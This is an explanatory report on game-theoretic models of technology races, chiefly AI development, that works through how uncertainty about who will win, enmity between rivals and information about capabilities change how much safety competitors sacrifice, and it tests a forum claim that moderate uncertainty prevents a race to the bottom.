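# Uncertainty about the path of a technology and the willingness to race at the expense of safety

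## Background: races in which safety costs speed

A technology race is a contest between firms, states or research teams to be first with a powerful technology, such as a nuclear weapon, a spacecraft or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In some of these races, competitors must divide the same money, staff and time between speed and safety, and a careless winner can cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the losers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early formal model of how much safety competitors will give up to win. In that model, rivals who know they are evenly matched drop all their precautions.

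Nearly a decade later, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that real competitors often do not race to the bottom on safety. In a summary of their research posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, they observed that the top AI laboratories regularly publish results on capabilities but still invest significantly in safety research. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of the technology. They argue that if it is even moderately unclear how the technology will develop, competitors who know they are close will not race to the bottom, because the extra chance of winning is not worth the risk of an accident.

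Their remark about the laboratories comes without figures, and path uncertainty is only one candidate explanation for it. Competitors would also stay careful if they did not much mind a rival's success, or if they were further apart than they look from outside. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the peer-reviewed article behind the summary, is also more guarded. Its abstract states that states which discover they are close "drastically reduce safety to win". Both statements can be true if a small lead nearly settles the race described in the abstract but not the one described in the forum post. But then much depends on the words "even moderately", and only a calculation can show how much uncertainty is enough.

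The problem has since become part of public debate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a familiar obstacle in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: a firm may be unwilling to hold back because it expects its competitors to keep going.

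### The tradeoff

The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between making a technology safer and reaching it sooner when the same resources cannot do both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that face this constraint as they race to artificial general intelligence.

Grocery delivery in India is an everyday example of competition on speed at the expense of safety. Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart advertised delivery within ten minutes, and their riders complained that tight deadlines meant driving fast in traffic and bad weather. In January 2026, after strikes and meetings with the labour minister, the companies agreed to drop the promise, as Hindustan Times reported in *Why govt asked Blinkit, Zepto, other quick-commerce platforms to step back*. But the government issued no ban, and a Zepto rider quoted in Hindustan Times'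 *Quick commerce platforms to drop ‘10-minute delivery’ vow* said that his incentives and rating still depended on how many orders he delivered and how fast.

When a delivery rider crashes, the rider bears most of the harm and the rival companies bear none. In the races that Armstrong and his successors study, however, a disaster harms the winner and the losers alike, so even a purely selfish competitor has a reason to be careful.

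Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web tool for exploring a related model by Trager and four co-authors, draws the tradeoff between safety and performance as a curve that shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve. Competitors can then keep the gain as safety or trade it for performance, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes conditions under which they trade all of it and the technology ends up as risky as before. The game in the next few paragraphs uses the simplest possible curve, a straight line on which each added unit of safety lowers performance by one unit.

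### The game

Two competitors, *i* and *j*, want the same technology. Each starts with a capability *x*, measured before any reduction for safety. For a state, Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind attributes such as national income and military spending, which hardly change during a short race. Each competitor then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the technology works without disaster if that competitor wins. A winner that chose *s* = 0.8 therefore runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. A competitor's performance, *k* = *x* − *s*, is its capability minus its safety level, and higher performance helps it win. Both choose their safety levels once and cannot revise them after seeing the other's choice.

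Each competitor's capability, *x*, is a random number between 0 and μ, the capability spread, with every value equally likely. The gap, Δ, is the leader's capability minus the laggard's, and is zero in a tied race. Two random capabilities lie μ/3 apart on average, while abandoning safety altogether adds at most 1 to a competitor's performance. When μ is 6, the average gap is therefore 2, twice what a laggard could gain by abandoning safety. When μ is 0.6, the average gap is 0.2, which a laggard can close with a small reduction in safety.

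Chance enters next. A contest success function is a formula that turns the competitors' performances into chances of winning, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logistic one:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Each side's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two performances and on the number *m*, the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, both sides have an even chance however much they invest. As *m* grows, a given lead makes winning more likely, and when *m* is infinite the better performer always wins. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that *m* is infinite. Some later papers use σ for the amount of noise, which corresponds to 1/*m*, so a high σ means that luck matters a lot.

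It remains to say what the outcomes are worth. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides, whoever caused it. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. At η = 0 a competitor does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might hate each other even more than that, and leave the possibility aside. The expected payoff is then

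$$u_i = s_i \cdot P(i \text{ wins}) + (1-\eta)\, s_j \cdot P(j \text{ wins})$$

The first term covers the case in which *i* wins without a disaster, and the second covers the case in which *j* wins without one. A disaster adds nothing, so there is no term for it.

Enmity, η, is the loss a competitor would suffer from a rival's safe win divided by the loss it would suffer from a disaster, with both losses measured relative to its own safe win. Only the relative spacing of these three outcomes affects its choices. Two governments may therefore detest each other and still have a low η if both expect a disaster to kill everyone and a defeat merely to humiliate them.

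For example, suppose both competitors have capability 1, enmity is 0.5 and decisiveness is 2. If *j* chooses a safety level of 0.8 and *i* cuts its own to 0.6, their performances are 0.2 and 0.4. The logistic formula gives *i*, which leads by 0.2, a 60 percent chance of winning. The expected payoff for *i* is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from its own safe win plus 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 from its rival's, or 0.52 in total. The chance of a disaster is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 32 percent.

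If *i* had matched its rival's safety level of 0.8, each would have won half the time, and *i*'s expected payoff would have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Cutting safety therefore raised *i*'s chance of winning by ten percentage points but lowered its expected payoff. With higher decisiveness and higher enmity, the same cut can raise the expected payoff.

### What "equilibrium" means here

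A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution to games of this sort, is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The pair of safety levels 0.6 and 0.8 is not an equilibrium, since *i* would do better to go back up to 0.8.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain equilibrium using two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than sit in the shop they prefer. Sitting together in either shop is an equilibrium because neither friend has a reason to leave alone, even though one of them likes the other shop better. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good, and a game may have several.

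In a race, the equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach it in practice: one team cuts its precautions slightly, the others respond by cutting theirs, and this continues until no team gains from another cut. The process can end at a level of danger that no team wanted. From here on, "disaster risk" means the chance that the race ends in a disaster when the teams choose their equilibrium safety levels.

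### Five things a competitor may not know

"Uncertainty" can refer to at least five different gaps in a competitor's knowledge, and they do not all push it the same way.

A competitor may not know who will win, even when it knows exactly what both sides have invested. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. The Soviets, who were behind, had already made the same discovery but failed to apply it to their nuclear programme. Nobody could have predicted this from the two countries' resources, and *m* measures this kind of luck.

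A competitor may also not know which approach works. Emery-Xu and colleagues use *m* to represent this too. They expect decisiveness to be low where researchers have to search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high where the new technology is an iteration of an old one. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the formula doesn't represent separate approaches, so competitors cannot choose between two routes or both bet on the same wrong one. They also cannot both fail, because their chances of winning always add up to one. This last limitation is a problem for Roussel and colleagues, who describe their σ as uncertainty about whether artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is possible at all. Their game ends with either a safe win for one side or a catastrophe, never with the technology turning out to be unbuildable, so σ can express only doubt about who will build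 it.

A competitor may also not know its own capability, even though it can count its staff and computers. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that AI researchers have a clear idea of their resources but not of how hard AI is or "what routes are most likely to lead there", which leaves them "effectively ignorant" of their own capability. The 2013 model therefore already included a form of path uncertainty, under another name. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this ignorance from low decisiveness, where a competitor knows its performance but faces a noisy result. A competitor ignorant of its own capability has a deeper problem, because it cannot tell whether its resources contribute to progress at all and must choose one safety level without knowing whether it is strong or weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this as an extreme case, since real states usually have some understanding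 of how to build the technology they are pursuing.

The most familiar unknown in a race is the rival's capability. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, worked in closed cities that most maps left out. Models of races distinguish between no information, where competitors know nobody's capability, including their own; private information, where each knows only its own; and public information, where each knows both. When capabilities are private, a competitor cannot set its safety level according to the actual gap in capability. It needs a rule that assigns a safety level to each capability it might have, and the equilibrium is a pair of such rules.

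Finally, a competitor may not know how dangerous the technology is. During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he and others stayed worried until after the first test. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a related problem, in which states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The game above leaves all of this out. It assumes that a competitor that sets *s* at 0.8 knows its risk is 20 percent, but a real competitor might believe its risk is 20 percent when it is actually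 50 percent.

In this report, "path uncertainty" means luck in the outcome and ignorance of the right approach. The claim that uncertainty restrains a race covers only these two, and it doesn't imply that a competitor uncertain about its rival, or about the danger, will be careful for the same reason. The claim also requires that competitors agree on how uncertain the path is and know that they agree. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides know *m*, and they concede in their conclusion that a state that thinks the race is mostly luck might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks otherwise.

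## When the better performer always wins

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best performance always wins, however small its lead, so the only luck is in the capabilities that teams randomly receive at the start. The model allows any number of teams, but two are enough to show how safety collapses. How far safety falls depends on what the teams know about those capabilities.

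### When both capabilities are known

Suppose a leader has capability 1.45 and a laggard has capability 1, so the gap Δ is 0.45, and enmity η is 0.9. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its performance is 0.65. The laggard can win for certain by setting its own safety just under 0.35, for an expected payoff of about 0.35. If it lets the leader win, it expects only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η = 0.1 to it. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader and wins, so 0.8 is too high a safety level for the leader.

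Suppose the leader chooses 0.5 instead. To win, the laggard would have to go below 0.05, and winning at that level is worth less than 0.05. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The laggard gains nothing from another cut, so it stops.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the laggard must go below *s* − Δ, and its payoff from winning is then just under *s* − Δ. Its payoff from losing is (1 − η)*s*. Undercutting pays only if the first amount is larger, which is the case when *s* is greater than Δ/η. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

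$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

The gap protects the leader because the laggard must be less safe than the leader by at least Δ to win. In a tied race there is no gap, so a team that slightly undercuts its rival's safety gets almost *s*, while a team that doesn't gets at most an even chance of winning. Undercutting is better at every safety level above zero, as long as there is any enmity. Both teams end up taking no precautions, and disaster is certain. If both had kept full safety, each could have expected a payoff of 0.55 at an enmity of 0.9. But neither can improve its outcome alone, since a team that restores its precautions loses to a rival that has none, and the disaster happens anyway.

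An exact tie is rare when capabilities are random, but a near tie is almost as bad. At η = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.09 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. With a capability spread of 1.44, about 12 percent of races are at least that close.

Armstrong and colleagues do not say what safety level the laggard chooses. Emery-Xu and colleagues let decisiveness grow without limit in their model and find that the laggard's safety is 1 − η times the leader's. In the example, the laggard's safety is 0.05, which gives it a performance of 0.95, the same as the leader's. The leader still wins in the limit, but if it chose more safety, its performance would fall below the laggard's.

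### When capabilities are hidden

With no information, both teams face the same problem and choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. This changes the result only if its rival was ahead by less than ε, so its chance of winning rises by just ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth η*s*, so the gain is η*s*ε/μ. The cost is ε/2, because the team runs the added risk in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two are equal at

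$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{2\eta}\right)$$

With private information, the equilibrium rule for a team with capability *x* is

$$s(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{x}{1+\eta}\right)$$

At an enmity of 0.9, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.26, a team with 1.5 chooses 0.79, and a team with 1.9 or more takes every precaution. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom has to live with the risk it has taken on, and cutting safety costs it little. A strong team expects to win and has more reason to protect what it wins. (With *n* teams, 2η becomes *n*η in the first formula, and 1 + η becomes 1 + (*n* − 1)η in the second.)

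Strong teams also become easier to catch under this rule, because they use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings performances closer together. If no team is strong enough for full safety, then at η = 0.9 the range of performances is only 47 percent as wide as the range of capabilities. A small cut in safety therefore lets a team overtake about twice as many possible rivals as it would if every team chose the same safety level. This is a large part of why private information is more dangerous than no information, even though a team is guessing about its rival in both cases.

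### The risk in a two-team race

Disaster risk is the winner's average chance of failure over all the capabilities that the two teams might have. With no information it is simply 1 − μ/2η, or zero once μ reaches 2η. For the other two cases, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues reduce to

$$D_{\text{private}} = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{2\mu}{3(1+\eta)} & \mu < 1+\eta \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1+\eta)^2}{3\mu^2} & \mu \ge 1+\eta \end{cases}$$

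$$D_{\text{public}} = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{\mu}{3\eta} & \mu < \eta \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta}{\mu}-\dfrac{\eta^2}{3\mu^2} & \mu \ge \eta \end{cases}$$

At an enmity of 0.9, this gives the following risks of disaster:

| Capability spread (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| 1.44 | 20.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |

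Risk decreases down every column, because teams gain less by skimping on safety when μ is larger. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is no safety, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues think μ is hard to change, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little.

Their most surprising result is that knowledge is dangerous. In the abstract, they claim without qualification that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and about their own. The claim about teams' own capabilities holds throughout their model, since having no information is never more dangerous than having private or public information. The claim about each other's capabilities does not always hold. At η = 0.9, public information is slightly safer than private information when μ is below about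 1.44, the point at which they are equally dangerous. With less enmity, the difference can be large. At η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent with private information, 42 percent with public information, and zero with no information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, where they advise encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher. They add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

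At μ = 4, public information is almost three times as dangerous as private information, because the winner takes risks in different circumstances. With private information, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is below 1.9. Since the stronger team wins, both teams must be below 1.9, which happens in about 23 percent of races. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever its rival's capability is within 0.9 of its own, which happens in about 40 percent of races. For example, two teams with capability 3 each would take no precautions with public information, although they would take every precaution with private information.

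Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew which routes lead to AI. If they were right, learning which routes work would move the field from the first column of the table to the second, and at μ = 1.44 the risk of disaster would rise from 20 to 49.5 percent.

A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, doubted this part of the result. In the model, each laboratory picks a level of precaution and keeps it until the end, but a laboratory whose leaders come to believe that their current work is dangerous may well spend much more on safety. The objection is reasonable if laboratories learn about danger as well as progress, but in the model, a team that learns its capability learns nothing new about how risky a given safety level is.

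### The cliff

The abstract of Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 version in *AI and Society* adds the condition "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

In comments included in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage said the version of the model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was probably too simple to fit reality and was most useful for probing assumptions. For instance, he doubted that safety always reduces performance, since customers may reward careful firms. The collapse, however, results mainly from the assumption that the better performer wins, however small its lead.

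If two tied teams both choose a safety level of 0.8 and enmity is 0.9, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.44. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.001, it wins for certain and its expected payoff rises to 0.799. A smaller cut would also guarantee the win while giving up less safety, so there is always a cut small enough for the gain to outweigh the loss.

*Superintelligence 28* sensibly objects to the idea that races drive safety to the minimum. A team that spends nothing on safety is competing for a world worth nothing, so it would often prefer a lower chance of winning a more valuable one. A tied team in this model can't make that trade, because being even slightly safer than its rival reduces its chance of winning to zero.

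The 2018 LessWrong post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, much of it worked out with Nuño Sempere, attributes the collapse to this jump. In its starting model, two players with equal resources divide them between capabilities and safety. Whoever puts more into capabilities wins, so each player's payoff has a "cliff" along the line where both put in the same amount. The post states without proof that the players would race even if they saw a rival's success as better than a disaster. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a known tie produces zero safety at any enmity above zero.

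The post then replaces the cliff with a slope, so that spending a little more on capabilities raises the chance of winning a little. In the notation used here, player *i* gains from a small cut in safety only if

$$\frac{\text{relative fall in } s_i}{\text{relative rise in } P(i \text{ wins})} < 1 - \frac{(1-\eta)\,s_j}{s_i}$$

The right-hand side is the share of its expected prize that *i* loses if *j* wins instead. When both are equally safe, it equals η. For the two teams tied at 0.8, a cut of 0.01 is a relative fall of 1.25 percent, so at η = 0.9 it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by at least about 1.39 percent of its current value, from 50 to 50.7 percent. If the chance of winning rises gently as safety falls, the cut may not raise it enough. At the cliff the chance rises infinitely steeply, so the left-hand side is zero and every small cut is worthwhile.

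The rival's safety matters too. If *j* is careful enough that (1 − η)*s<sub>j</sub>* exceeds *s<sub>i</sub>*, the right-hand side is negative, and *i* should become safer even though this lowers its chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.5, that happens when *j* is more than twice as safe as *i*.

A reckless rival has the opposite effect. The post considers a player who is behind a much less careful rival. As the player shifts towards the rival's allocation, its chance of winning rises linearly to one half and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. In this case, a player with no enmity should cut safety if its chance of winning is below one in four, and stop cutting when its chance reaches one in four. The post originally concluded that the decision to start cutting also depends on the player's initial safety, but a commenter found an error in the algebra, and the author agreed.

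For example, suppose the player has a 10 percent chance of winning and a safety level of 0.9, while its rival's safety level is 0.09. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 17 percent. If the player cuts its safety level to about 0.6 and this raises its chance of winning to 25 percent, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 22 percent. Reducing safety can therefore be the responsible choice for a team that cares only about avoiding disaster, although a team that wrongly believes its rival is reckless could reason the same way.

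According to the post, not knowing a rival's capability also has some of the same effect as luck, because it makes a team's chance of winning, as the team sees it, rise gradually with its performance instead of jumping. In a later comment on the post, the person who had summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found this a more satisfying explanation of why information is dangerous than the one in the 2013 paper. On this view, anything that smooths the jump, including ignorance about rivals, will probably improve safety. The commenter added that such jumps mostly don't exist in reality, so letting teams learn more about each other probably does little harm.

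This convincingly explains the tied race, but it doesn't explain the whole table. Private information also removes the cliff, yet at μ = 0.5 it is slightly more dangerous than public information, because weak teams know they are weak and have little to lose.

The commenter thought real races lack a cliff because nobody is sure who will win and because a team that comes second may still capture much of the value. If second place is just a milder defeat, the second reason amounts to lower enmity, which makes the cliff shorter but doesn't remove it. Two teams that know they are tied would still cut their safety to nothing, and of the two reasons, only doubt about who will win would change that.

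## How chance lowers the return to cutting corners

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that doubt to the model. They keep the game of 2013 but replace the rule that the better performer always wins with the logistic contest success function. Under that formula, the odds that *i* wins are

$$\frac{P(i \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ wins})} = e^{m(k_i - k_j)}$$

The race works like a lottery in which the competitor that performs better holds more tickets. A competitor that leads its rival by 1 holds about seven times as many tickets at *m* = 2, 148 times as many at *m* = 5, and about 22,000 times as many at *m* = 10.

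A competitor gets a lead of exactly 1 if it drops all its safety precautions while an equally capable rival keeps all of its own. This raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 73 percent at *m* = 1, 88 percent at *m* = 2 and 99 percent at *m* = 5. At *m* = 5, the careful competitor therefore almost never wins by luck, but luck still matters a good deal when performances are close, since a lead of 0.1 wins only 62 percent of the time.

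### An old result about prizes

Economists studied how luck affects effort long before anyone applied the idea to dangerous technologies. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) modeled workers who compete for fixed prizes. Each worker's output is effort plus a random error, and the worker with the highest output gets the top prize. A little extra effort changes the result only if it turns a narrow loss into a win, so its value depends on how often the finish is close. When luck spreads outputs widely, close finishes are rare and workers put in less effort. Suppose the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in effort, with steepness *m*. If two workers are equal, a small increase in effort by one raises that worker's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the increase, so halving *m* halves the incentive.

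Luck discourages effort, which is a problem for an employer. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) studies prizes that guarantee as much effort as possible when the employer knows little about the noise, and points out that the guarantee can shrink to almost nothing unless the spread of the noise is limited. In a technology race, cutting safety plays the role of effort, so luck protects other people by discouraging it.

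Gordon Tullock's *Efficient rent-seeking* (1980) concerns people who spend resources competing for a prize of a given value, such as a government privilege. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes Tullock's formula as

$$\frac{P(i \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ wins})} = \left(\frac{C_i}{C_j}\right)^m$$

where *C* is what each side spends. If two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *mV*/4 in equilibrium, provided *m* is no higher than 2. Here too, effort falls in proportion to decisiveness.

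Emery-Xu and colleagues cite *The Strategic Equivalence of Rent-Seeking, Innovation, and Patent-Race Games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) to justify using such formulas for research. A simple case shows why a lottery can model a research contest. If each research project produces an idea of random quality and the best idea wins, a laboratory with 20 projects beats a laboratory with 10 two times out of three, as in Tullock's formula at *m* = 1.

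*Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) explains that luck multiplies effort in Tullock's formula and is added to effort in the logistic formula. Hirshleifer saw that this difference affects whether peace, in which both sides spend nothing, can be an equilibrium. In Tullock's contest it never is, because the smallest effort raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. The same jump ruins the tied race in the 2013 model. In the logistic contest, the first unit of effort raises that chance only slightly, and peace lasts as long as *mV*/4 is no greater than the cost of that unit. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize *V* is worth 100, *m* is 0.04 and a unit of effort costs 1, so the first unit gains a side no more than it costs.

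Full safety is the race's equivalent of peace. If *m* is low enough, neither side gains by being the first to abandon it.

### Why the logistic form

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the logistic formula because they think the size of the gap matters in a race for a new technology. They note that scientists in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme cited their rival's potential to catch up as a reason to favour performance over safety. This suggests that gaps matter, but a ratio also measures a gap, so the examples don't favour the logistic formula over one that uses a ratio.

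Emery, Park and Trager (2022) give a better reason for using the difference between performances rather than their ratio in an earlier draft of their article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The ratio form breaks down when they average over random capabilities, because the denominator can be zero. Performance in this model can even be negative, when a weak competitor takes many precautions, and a ratio of negative performances makes no sense. They also borrow an argument from Hirshleifer, who thought ratios suited idealised battles with full information and differences suited messier ones, where the loser can find refuge and the winner gets tired. Secret research programmes certainly lack full information, but Hirshleifer was mainly explaining why a side that gives up may still keep something.

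The choice of formula affects the results. In the logistic formula, only the difference in performance counts, so two tied strong rivals behave exactly like two tied weak ones. In a ratio formula such as Tullock's, a strong competitor gains less from the same cut in safety because the cut is a smaller share of its performance. With Tullock's formula, *m* = 5 and an enmity of 0.9, tied rivals with capability 1 would choose a safety level of about 0.31, while tied rivals with capability 3 would choose 0.92.

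Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss Conrad and Spaniel's objection that the logistic formula lacks decreasing returns to scale. They reply that this should make little difference because winning matters so much to states, and mention that the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. The example shows how much a state will spend to win, but it provides little evidence of how much each extra dollar improves the state's chances, which is what the formula describes.

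### The tied race

Suppose two competitors have the same capability, know that they do, and have both chosen a safety level *s*. Each wins half the time. One considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut in safety gives the team a lead of ε, which raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth η*s*, as in the 2013 model, so the gain from the cut is *m*η*s*ε/4.

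The cost is ε/2, as it was for teams with no information. The competitor keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and stops when

$$\frac{m\,\eta\,s}{4} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \min\left(1, \frac{2}{m\eta}\right)$$

This formula is not in the article but is derived here from the payoff that Emery-Xu and colleagues published. They prove that the game with known capabilities has exactly one equilibrium for every *m* above zero, and they compute the safety levels numerically. The equilibrium conditions in Emery and colleagues' draft give the same formula when the gap is zero.

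The argument considers only small cuts to safety, but a large cut would not raise a competitor's expected payoff either. As a competitor cuts safety further below its rival's level, it has fewer defeats left to turn into wins, and each win is worth less. Its expected payoff therefore has a single peak, which it has already reached at equilibrium.

For example, two tied competitors with full safety and an enmity of 0.9 each expect a payoff of 0.55. At *m* = 2, if one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises to 55 percent, but its expected payoff falls to 0.54. At *m* = 5, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 62 percent and its expected payoff to 0.60, so full safety cannot last.

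The competitors in the model choose only once and at the same time, but imagining that they take turns shows how far safety then falls. At *m* = 5, the best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of about 0.81. The best reply to 0.81 is 0.68, and the next replies are 0.58 and 0.53. The cuts keep shrinking, and safety settles at 0.44. Each competitor now expects a payoff of 0.24, less than half of what it expected at the start, and still wins half the time.

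Competitors stop cutting safety because the gain from winning rather than losing, η*s*, falls as they become less safe, while a further cut carries the same penalty, ε/2, at any safety level. Hirshleifer's contest lacks this limit because its prize keeps its full value however hard the rivals fight. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun find that some players randomise how much they spend when that contest has little noise.

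The table applies the formula to tied races at two levels of enmity. The second column gives a competitor's chance of winning if it drops all safety while an equally capable rival drops none.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with no safety | Safety level at η = 0.9 | Disaster risk at η = 0.9 | Disaster risk at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
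| 3 | 95% | 0.74 | 26% | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.44 | 56% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.22 | 78% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.11 | 89% | 80% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At *m* = 2.2, a competitor does not cut safety at all, even though abandoning it could win nine races out of ten. A win without any safety is certain to end in disaster, so the extra wins would be worthless, and smaller cuts gain too little to justify the added risk. Above that point, risk climbs quickly until it passes 50 percent at *m* = 4.4, then rises slowly. Lower enmity delays the climb, to *m* = 4 when η is 0.5, but competitors always make some cuts once *m* exceeds 2/η.

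### How much uncertainty is "moderate"?

In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues claimed that even moderate uncertainty keeps close rivals from racing to the bottom, but they gave no value of *m*. In the article, they describe *m* = 5 as moderate and *m* = 10 as high. At *m* = 5 and an enmity of 0.9, tied rivals give up more than half their safety, and the race is more likely than not to end in disaster.

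The summary's claim would hold if a race to the bottom meant giving up all safety, since tied rivals never do that at any finite *m*. But the claim would then not be reassuring, because it would also hold at *m* = 20, where the risk of disaster is 89 percent.

The claim holds up much better at *m* = 2. The formula gives full safety at every enmity up to 1, so even rivals who consider defeat as bad as a disaster don't cut corners. A reckless competitor would beat a careful equal 88 percent of the time. That could be called moderate uncertainty, but it is considerably more than at *m* = 5, so the summary is correct only if "moderate" has its ordinary meaning rather than the article's.

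Emery and colleagues' draft, written two months before the summary, was less optimistic. It says that as *m* falls, rivals who are close in capability "will continue to implement relatively risky strategies". The published article instead emphasizes how rapidly both sides become safer as *m* falls, even when they are tied. Both descriptions fit the formula, because when *m* falls from 10 to 5, tied rivals double their safety from 0.22 to 0.44 but remain very dangerous.

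Most rivals are not exactly tied, and a known gap usually makes a race safer. Even so, the average race is far from safe. When capabilities are public and the capability spread is 1.44, the draft reports an expected safety level of 0.69 at *m* = 4 and 0.53 at *m* = 7, or disaster risks of 31 and 47 percent. (The draft gives the enmity for these figures as 0.2, which must be a slip, since at *m* = 4 every competitor would then be fully safe. The figures fit an enmity of 0.9, the value in the draft's main graph.)

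Competitors act on their beliefs about decisiveness, which may be wrong. If tied rivals with an enmity of 0.9 both think *m* is 10 when it is really 2, they choose a safety level of 0.22 and run a 78 percent risk of disaster. Had they known the true value, the race would have been perfectly safe. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can create unnecessary danger.

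The value of *m* also can only be interpreted relative to how much safety lowers performance. The model assumes that full safety lowers it by one unit. If the loss were only half a unit, each cut in safety would add half as much to a team's lead, and a race with *m* = 5 would be as safe as one with *m* = 2.5 is in the model. The risk in a tied race at an enmity of 0.9 would then be 11 percent instead of 56 percent. A race with little luck in it can therefore be fairly safe if precautions barely slow anyone down. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether a real race has a low *m* just from how unpredictable the research is.

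### Decisiveness when capabilities vary

In Proposition 4, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider disaster risk averaged over random capabilities. They state that with no information or private information, this risk always rises with *m* unless it is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher as *m* approaches infinity than as it approaches zero, which leaves open what happens in between. In their simulations, risk rises sharply with *m* and then declines mildly once *m* is above 20. The formula for tied races has no such decline, so the decline must come from unequal races, probably because a little luck occasionally lets a careless laggard win.

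The case of no information is easy to check. A competitor that doesn't know its own capability has to work with an average: how much would a small lead raise its chance of winning, over all the capabilities that it and its rival might have? Call this average slope *g*. Their formula for safety then amounts to

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{2\eta g}\right)$$

In a tied race, *g* is *m*/4, which gives 2/(*m*η) again. When capabilities vary, many races are too lopsided for a small cut in safety to affect who wins, so *g* is lower and competitors are safer. With a capability spread of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk is zero until *m* reaches about 4.8. It is 1 percent at *m* = 5 and 11 percent at *m* = 10, and approaches the 2013 model's 20 percent as *m* goes to infinity.

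At *m* = 5, competitors who don't know their own capability are almost perfectly safe, while those who know they are tied face a 56 percent risk. The summary's optimistic claim is explicitly about rivals who know they are close, so the low risk among competitors who don't know their own capability does not support it.

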